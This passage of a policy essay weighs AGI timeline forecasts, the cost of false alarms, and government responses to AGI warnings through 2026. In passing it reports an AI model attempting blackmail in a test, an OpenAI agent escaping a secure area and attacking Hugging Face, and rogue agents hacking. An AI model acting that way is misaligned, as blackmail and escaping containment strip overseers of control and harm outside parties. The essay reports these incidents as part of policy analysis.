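| Panel's experts | The same | Median 2050, if it happens this century |

These forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest because they are about different events. Someone could consistently expect Legg's minimal AGI in 2027 and the panel's version decades later. The panel's standard is demanding because a system that outperformed every kind of professional except, say, judges would fail it. According to The Decoder, Legg expected full AGI, which would include achievements such as developing new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

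The panel's forecast also gives a substantial chance that AGI will arrive earlier than the medians suggest. The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and, if so, a 25 percent chance that this would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 20 percent chance of AGI, by a strict definition, within 13 years, even in the forecast that sceptics are most likely to cite.

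### Which way forecasters have been wrong

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but their six-month predictions would have done well if read as six to 18 months.

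AI progressed faster in mathematics than almost everybody expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. The panel also underestimated progress over a shorter period. In spring 2026, its experts predicted that by the end of the year models would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

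This record is a good reason not to dismiss short timelines, but it covers AI's performance on tests of ability better than its effects on the world. Most forecasters expected little effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026, and they were right. A voter who was told in 2023 to expect an upheaval is more likely to judge the warning by what has happened to jobs than by a mathematical proof.

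Some forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, described an explosive acceleration in AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later revised that estimate to about 75 percent. Readers may also have misunderstood the scenario, which described the year the forecasters considered most likely, though their median estimates were later. A forecaster could give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still see a 60 percent chance that AGI comes after it.

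### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for acting on an uncertain forecast, which is to take a precaution when it costs less than the average loss it would prevent. Suppose heating an orchard costs a fruit grower 1 unit a night and stops a frost from destroying fruit worth 20 units. Over 100 nights with a 10 percent chance of frost, heating costs 100 units, while doing nothing costs about 200, because frost comes on about ten of them. Over 100 nights with a 3 percent chance, heating still costs 100 units, but doing nothing costs only about 60.

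In general, if preparing costs C and avoids a loss of L, and the event has probability p, it is worth preparing when pL > C, or

p > C/L.

The grower's threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent, so the grower should run the heaters on many nights when frost is unlikely. The heaters will usually turn out to have been unnecessary, but that doesn't make running them a mistake.

By the same reasoning, the democratic-preparedness argument needs only a credible chance of AGI. Erdil told Patel that there was perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would start improving itself very rapidly within three years, while Kokotajlo thought it more than 50 percent likely. With a threshold of 5 percent, both should prepare, and they did agree that society needed a plan either way. But if a preparation costs 5 units and avoids the same loss of 20, the threshold is 25 percent, and only Kokotajlo should make it. The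 exact probability therefore matters most for expensive measures, and hardly at all for cheap ones that would be useful whenever AGI arrives.

L includes only the loss that the preparation would prevent. If emergency powers would work half the time, they prevent an average loss of 10 instead of 20, and the threshold doubles to 10 percent. The probability must also cover only the period in which the measure would be useful, so the panel's 20 percent chance by 2039 should not be used for a measure that would be obsolete by 2032.

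The rule is also risky to apply to catastrophes. If the loss is 20,000 units, the threshold falls to 0.005 percent, and almost any frightening story would justify spending 1 unit. No forecaster can reliably tell a chance of 0.005 percent from one of 0.0005 percent, and a government that accepted every such story would run out of money. Proponents of disclosure therefore need evidence that AGI soon is a real possibility, as well as that the danger is large. They had that evidence in late 2026, when even Erdil, who was arguing for the slower view, gave rapid self-improvement at least a one-in-ten chance.

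### The cost of crying wolf

The grower's heaters will still work after a false alarm, but people may stop listening to warnings. In 2023 one member of the AI-risk community feared that the year's warnings had succeeded too early. They thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30. If so, 2028 would come without a catastrophe, and the scientists and politicians who had staked their reputations on the danger would look silly. People would remember the warnings as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about running out of natural resources that many later treated as a failed prophecy. It would then be harder to get anyone to listen to the next warning, which might come when the danger was greatest.

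Some readers replied that AI would keep doing impressive things even if AGI were decades away, so nobody would think the warnings had been about nothing. The writer found this plausible or even likely, and events since then have supported it. But another reader thought impressive AI could make matters worse. If hundreds of millions of people use AI every day and benefit from it, they may conclude that the people who warned them were wrong and nearly deprived them of something wonderful.

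A loss of trust can be added to the cost-loss rule. Suppose a false alarm costs an extra K, because people ignore later warnings. Warning and preparing is then worthwhile when pL > C + (1 − p)K, which gives

p > (C + K)/(L + K).

With C at 1, L at 20 and K at 4, the threshold rises from 5 percent to about 21 percent. Kokotajlo's estimate would still justify a warning, but Erdil's no longer would. So the objection is serious if a false alarm really costs several times as much as the preparation.

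Staying silent can also reduce trust. If AGI arrived and the public learned that specialists had expected it and kept quiet, people would have good reason not to believe those specialists about whatever came next. Adding a loss of 4 for a missed warning lowers the threshold to about 18 percent. Nobody has measured either loss for AI.

### What tornado warnings show

The best evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore warnings comes from tornado warnings, because the US National Weather Service issues many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornadoes in the contiguous United States from 1986 to 2004. They found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An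 increase of one standard deviation in that share, a fairly large difference between places, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent.

Survey results are less consistent. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, also found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or otherwise protect themselves. Yet these people did not perceive more false alarms than others did, so it is unclear how the false alarms changed their behaviour. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and whether people protected themselves. Surprisingly, residents who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves.

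Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, asked people how they would respond to a hypothetical tornado warning. Those who thought the warning system gave many false alarms or missed many tornadoes trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less willing to take shelter.

Repeated false alarms probably do some harm, but they don't make people stop listening altogether. Many Americans still take shelter even though three in four tornado warnings prove false. Simmons and Sutter's data on deaths deserve more weight than survey answers, although places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways the study did not capture.

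The evidence applies only partly to AGI. A tornado warning comes from one agency with a long record, and people know within an hour whether it was right. Warnings about AGI come from hundreds of people who disagree, and it may take ten years to learn that a warning was wrong. Sheltering in a basement for half an hour is also a minor inconvenience, while a politician who champions an unpopular law may lose an election over it. These differences suggest that one conspicuous failure could hurt the credibility of AGI warnings more than one more false alarm hurts that of tornado warnings.

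Other differences make AGI warnings less likely to damage public trust if they prove wrong. Trainor and colleagues found that people disagree about what counts as a false alarm, and some may not call a tornado warning false if the tornado hits the next town. People could likewise see an AGI warning as a near miss if AI falls short of AGI but takes over much of office work. The public also hears from several groups, so one group's wrong forecast need not discredit the others.

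### How to state a forecast to officials

Specialists can limit the damage from a false alarm by making claims that would still be true if AGI came late. A minister who is told that AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2028 has little reason to feel misled if it doesn't, but may remember the year and forget the probability.

Probabilities also help people decide. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, 2015), volunteers repeatedly chose whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice they were given. Telling them the probability of freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. An official preparing for AGI also needs a probability, because some preparations are worth making at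 a lower probability than others. A range is more honest than a single number when forecasters disagree as widely as Erdil and Kokotajlo do.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) provides a good model on a narrower question. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of it being below 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of it being above 40. In March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, she publicly called her software forecasts much too conservative. By November METR reported up to 27 hours, close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Readers could follow this because she had published the whole range and her reasons for it.

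Along with the probability, officials need the forecaster's definition of AGI and the reasons for the forecast, partly so they can see whether two forecasts are independent. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. If several forecasters rely on that trend, their agreement on a date is weaker evidence than it seems, and they may all be wrong for the same reason.

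A warning should include the strongest dissent as well. In late 2026 that meant the poor results at Epoch AI and the short task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported from their own work. Critics also say that warnings about AGI advertise the companies' products, but that charge is less convincing when a warning includes the evidence against its forecast.

Finally, forecasters should say in advance what would change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that the AI Futures Project's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. He and his colleagues explained that new models had continued the fast trend, and that one had impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of how long a task such a system would need to handle from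 three years to one. An official who had heard only the dates, without these reasons, might have concluded that the group was guessing.

The group has been less careful with its headlines. In the full title of the November update, it said that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all", but in the text it said that a superhuman AI researcher was likely that year if nobody substantially slowed development. A busy minister may read only the title and miss those qualifications.

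A specialist briefing a minister in December 2026 could say that informed researchers put the chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029 at anywhere from 10 percent to more than 50 percent, and that a broader panel gave roughly a 20 percent chance that AI will beat strong professionals at every kind of desk work by 2039. The main reason for the high estimates is how fast AI is improving at long software tasks. The main reason for doubt is that it does much worse at ordinary office work. The minister should expect a lower estimate if the gap between software and office work is still growing at the end of 2027, and a higher one if AI has by then begun to design tests that METR's staff want to use.

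## What did legislatures and governments do once they were told?

By December 2026, governments had been hearing warnings about AGI for more than three years. If the democratic-preparedness argument is right, they should have used the time to prepare. Campos had predicted that they would join the race or, if AGI came before 2030, do little that helped. Both predictions were partly right. Within months of the first warnings, governments set up bodies to test AI models, and California later passed a disclosure law. But by late November 2026, Congress had not passed a general safety law for frontier developers.

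### The first response

On 24 May 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and his office said afterwards that they had discussed existential threats. Two weeks later he announced an international summit on AI safety. Also in June, he put Ian Hogarth, who had published his Financial Times essay in April, in charge of a £100 million government taskforce on advanced models.

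The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. Britain turned Hogarth's taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced one of its own. Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, more than any known model had used at the time, and to share the results of their safety tests.

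This is good evidence that warnings can move governments before anything has gone badly wrong. No advanced model had yet caused a disaster, and although ChatGPT's popularity had made ministers pay attention to AI, it doesn't explain why they were discussing extinction. Warnings were not the only influence. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that a Mission: Impossible film about a rogue AI had given the president plenty more to worry about.

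The institutes outlasted the rules. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Both countries dropped "safety" from their institutes' names that year, but the institutes kept testing models. The new administration inherited some experts and a working relationship with the companies, as Buchanan had wanted, but no power to make the companies cooperate.

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held much of the Senate's early work on AI in private forums. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call this a consequential mistake. Hickok had told a House committee in March 2023 that the country lacked the laws, public education and government expertise to manage the changes AI was bringing. That June, Hickok and Rotenberg wrote to Schumer to object to off-the-record meetings. The forums led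 to a roadmap in May 2024 that asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development, but not to a safety law. Public hearings might not have produced a safety law either, but voters would have heard what the companies were telling their senators.

### The House hearing of June 2025

On 25 June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that somebody could build "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027. His timeline was one of the shortest that anyone had given Congress, and the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that he repeated it several times. He said that America could win the race to build such systems, but that winning would not be enough without safety. He recommended tighter controls on chip exports, more federal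 capacity to test models, and faster use of AI by government agencies.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked for the AI Policy Network, said the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and the other towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risk of people losing control of AI systems. He also wanted narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. The third witness, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, was more worried that Americans would slow themselves down by thinking about everything that could go wrong.

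Clark and Beall had explained the danger along with the power, roughly as Karnofsky advised. The members' reactions were mixed. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said that nobody should release AGI, American or Chinese, until we know it is safe. Ritchie Torres wanted the country to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, because the first country to reach superintelligence would set the rules. Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, then asked how much safety work would slow the United States down. Clark replied that he saw no trade-off so far, and compared safety work to airbags, which he said lead people to buy more cars.

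Fourteen members asked questions, and at least four raised the danger of an AI acting against people's wishes. Neal Dunn asked whether he should worry that Claude had attempted blackmail in a test. Clark said no, because the companies do this research and publish it. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better." Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether any country that lost control could produce an independent AI that every other country would have to deal with. Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that conducts its own research. Beall answered that an AGI able to build its own successors was the "very clear red line" where the danger starts.

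Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter issue from that week, said the members showed an awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier, though its writer admitted this might be wishful thinking. The bills members brought were mostly about China. The committee's two leaders introduced one that day to keep Chinese AI models out of the federal government, and the chairman had already introduced another to track exported chips. Krishnamoorthi was still working on his AGI Safety Act.

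Members who wanted to prepare got little practical help. Ro Khanna asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should face compulsory checks by outsiders. Clark thought it was too early to say, because the government and the companies first had to design the tests, ideally within a year. Khanna then asked what to do about jobs, and Clark recommended collecting more data from AI companies. When Khanna asked, "Data is fine, but anything else?", Clark said they had to start with data. Beall warned that conversations about AI and work would "feel too early until it is too late". Klein had complained three months earlier that people who predicted AGI became vague when he asked what to do about it. Clark was similarly vague, although he expected the technology within 18 months.

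### State laws and the defence act

Six days after the hearing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip Trump's budget bill of a ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, StateScoop reported. Clark had argued against giving up state regulation without a federal framework, because there was so little time to act. Seth Moulton, a Democrat on the committee, hoped Clark's argument would influence his colleagues' votes.

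The margin is weak evidence of senators' views on AGI, however. The ban would have blocked at least 200 state laws, including laws on faked images and self-driving cars, by a Public Citizen count reported in Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). A senator could vote to keep those laws without having any view about AGI. The vote didn't settle the matter either. In September, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, who had championed the ban, said it was "not at all dead", according to Whitford's *State AI law moratorium proposal ‘not at all dead’* (2025). In March 2026 the White House announced a plan for national AI legislation that would override state laws, according to the law firm Proskauer.

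The vote left California free to act, and on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who disclose such dangers. These duties are close to what *A Right to Warn* had requested and to several of Ball and Kokotajlo's proposals. But SB 53 does not require a company to tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, so a developer could obey the law and still keep an AGI private for some time.

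SB 53 is probably the best example of a legislature preparing because of warnings. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more transparency at a time when no AI system had caused a catastrophe. Illinois has since passed a law on AI accountability, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the states were increasingly setting national standards while Congress could not agree on whether to let them.

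Congress passed one measure that names AGI. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, told the defence secretary to set up an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" by April 2026. The committee must study the technologies that could lead to AGI, assess how far rival countries have got, and propose how the military should adopt and govern such systems. The measure is modest compared with the crash programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended a year earlier, and it allows for both caution and competition. The committee's report to Congress is due at the end of January 2027, about when Clark forecast that the technology would arrive.

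### Emergency powers in Westminster

In Britain, ControlAI's briefings led to parliamentary action as well as signatures. According to a 2026 assessment that lgonza co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, the campaign had the support of 125 legislators by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. The House of Lords had also held two debates on superintelligence and the risk of extinction.

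On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment to the government's cyber security bill that he had drafted with ControlAI's help. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale or to cause severe loss of life. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

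The writer who changed their mind in 2023 had hoped for this kind of preparation, in which MPs can work out who may order a shutdown before anybody needs one. But proposing an amendment takes only a few willing members, and the House of Commons had not yet considered this one when the assessment came out in May.

lgonza's assessment compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it had recruited parliamentarians about as fast as any of them, with fewer resources and fewer advantages. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which demanded a climate change law, gathered 412 MPs' signatures in three and a half years with well over 100 staff, while ControlAI had no more than 15. However, the Big Ask had persuaded the government to promise a climate bill within 18 months of its launch, and Parliament passed the bill in 2008. After 16 months ControlAI had no such promise. Its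 task was harder, since most politicians already accepted climate change when the Big Ask began.

The writers disclosed that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that they let its staff comment on a draft. They published their comparison so that others could criticise it. They also reported that between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers in the technology department had at least 314 recorded meetings about AI with companies and their allies, and none with ControlAI. The campaign had concentrated on backbenchers, who can ask for a law but can't usually pass one against the government's wishes.

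By July 2026 Britain had a new prime minister, whose AI minister attends cabinet. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that the appointment was significant. Nobody has shown that the campaign caused the appointment. Berger also said she would count serious investment in British AI as part of success, because it would make the country less dependent on American and Chinese models, which shows that someone can fear the race and still want their own country to have a larger part in it.

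### Congress in 2026

American legislators' mood changed in the spring, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited it to selected customers. On 16 April a House subcommittee held a round table on AI, where Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), one expert said he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible rules.

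The executive branch acted first. In June Trump signed the order that called for a voluntary testing framework, which his officials then kept secret. Critics doubted the framework was voluntary in practice, and Lawfare called it de facto licensing. The administration thus took more control over frontier models than Congress had voted to give it, without the public debate a new law would have required.

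In July OpenAI revealed that an AI agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. By one account, OpenAI took a week to notice the escape. In early September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out too.

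Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that lawmakers were "jolted awake". Gold's sources said only one bill, sponsored by Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, had a chance of passing before 2027. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were considering a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

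It had several rivals:

| Sponsors | Main provisions | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models; override of state laws | Unpublished draft |
| Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Large developers publish safety frameworks; three-year override of state laws on AI development | Introduced in the House |
| Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Energy Department tests advanced AI, including for loss of control | Introduced in the Senate |
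| Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | "Kill switch" in powerful models; Homeland Security can order shutdowns | Introduced in the House |
| Bernie Sanders (independent) | Ban on superintelligence; pause in AI development | Planned |

Talks on the leading bill had stalled by 29 September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz was frustrated that the two parties did not yet agree on the text.

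Lawmakers disagreed about how far the bill should go, as Gold (2026) noted in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, within a day of reporting the bill's momentum. Cruz had described his aim as preventing catastrophes involving biological or nuclear threats, which is much narrower than what Sanders or Khanna wanted. Lawmakers also disagreed about overriding state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed it if the federal standard was too weak. A headline on the market news service Newsquawk relayed a report by Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. This is thin evidence, but if the report is true, it is awkward for Anthropic, whose co-founder had asked Congress for a federal framework.

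The House was about to leave for six weeks, and its speaker, Mike Johnson, saw no need to act before then. He said that the companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports both men's remarks and adds that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch, at the height of the alarm. By the end of the month, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one about electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

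Johnson and Trump had both heard the warnings. A leader who doesn't believe a warning, or who cares more about the race, can still do nothing. In a system like the American one, one such leader in the right office can block a law that many others want.

### After the midterms

Cantwell published her own principles in October, including a federal role in testing AI, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. More than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to an exit poll that Hickok and Rotenberg cite. The question covered AI and data centres together, so the result doesn't show how many of these voters were thinking about dangerous AI and how many about their electricity bills.

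AI then became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper told the two candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, in a letter that the Senate was "acting too slowly". Hickenlooper (2026) asked for a plan that the next leader could start on the first day, including outside evaluation of AI systems and rules to hold companies accountable. He also suggested a special committee on AI and asked colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction.

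Van Hollen, a candidate for majority leader, replied with his own plan. Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen proposed compulsory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, legal liability for the risks they create, and a bipartisan joint committee. Khanna had asked Clark about compulsory checks 17 months earlier, and Clark had said it was too early to decide.

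These are still promises from people seeking office or influence. Any bill would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and would then go to a president who had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Even so, senators were competing for their colleagues' votes partly on AI safety, which would have been hard to imagine when Wasil was explaining large language models to congressional staff.

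### Warnings or events?

Most reports attribute the activity in 2026 to recent events. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that hacking by groups of rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm such agents could do. Van Hollen cited recent cyber disruptions. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, observed that the parties now cooperate mostly in a crisis, as they did after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. LaCasse (2026), writing for an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Anthropic resignation had largely motivated the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill, but relied on Gold's sources and so does not independently confirm Gold's account.

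That account can't be complete, because much of the work was older. Thune and Klobuchar had gotten a similar bill through committee in the previous Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced theirs in September 2025, a year after they heard Toner and Saunders testify and ten months before OpenAI's agent escaped. Sobel's amendment came four months before the escape. Solender likewise found that the September warnings had revived existing proposals.

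Several sponsors had also heard the arguments long before the incidents. According to lgonza, Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI when ControlAI's campaign began. Moran, who wrote the "kill switch" bill with him, had asked Beall for a red line in June 2025. This suggests that some members got ideas from the warnings, and that the incidents later led others to listen. It isn't proof, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to attend hearings about it and to write bills.

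The distinction between a warning and an event is also less clear than it sounds. A resignation matters to Congress mainly because of what the person says on leaving, and the Anthropic researcher's message was close to what Hinton had said in 2023. The escape of OpenAI's agent was an event, but senators knew about it only because Hugging Face and then OpenAI disclosed it. The democratic-preparedness argument recommends this kind of disclosure.

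It may also take both warnings and events to make governments act. Hinton and Saunders got attention and hearings, but no party leader began negotiating a safety bill within days. The researcher who resigned in September spoke after a summer of incidents, when the claim was easier to believe. Without earlier warnings about loss of control, an official might have mistaken the escaped agent for an ordinary computer virus.

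So far, preparation and a warning shot together have not been enough in Washington. In 2023 the writer had hoped that a prepared government would act within weeks of a warning shot. Four months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had several draft bills but had passed none. The incident may have been too small, since the attack hurt a start-up and killed nobody. Or the preparation may have been too limited, because a draft bill is of little use until its supporters have settled disputes such as the one over state laws.

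The content of the proposals could help show how much the warnings contributed. If the hacking incidents alone had moved legislators, their bills should deal mainly with hacking. Many do, but Hickenlooper suggested a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Hawley and Blumenthal want tests for loss of control. Specialists had been warning about both for years. Early drafts and staff notes would be better evidence, because they would show when such ideas entered a bill and who suggested them.

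A comparison of briefed and unbriefed legislators would be more convincing. Suppose ControlAI had briefed 100 MPs before July 2026, and 100 similar MPs had never met its staff. Before OpenAI's disclosure, 30 of the briefed MPs and 10 of the others supported emergency shutdown powers. If support then rose to 60 and 20, the incident won over 30 of the briefed MPs but only 10 of the others, so the briefings had prepared people to react. If it rose to 40 and 20, the incident won over 10 in each group, so the briefings had gained some early supporters without making anybody readier to respond. If it rose to 70 in both groups, the incident accounted for most of the support, and the briefings made no difference to its final level.

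Nobody has published a comparison of legislators who were briefed with those who were not. Existing records would give a biased answer, because the MPs who accept a briefing differ from those who ignore the email. ControlAI finds most of its contacts by writing to strangers, so it could avoid this bias in a legislature it has not yet approached by choosing at random which members to invite first. It could then ask both the invited members and the others for their views, and ask again after the next serious incident.
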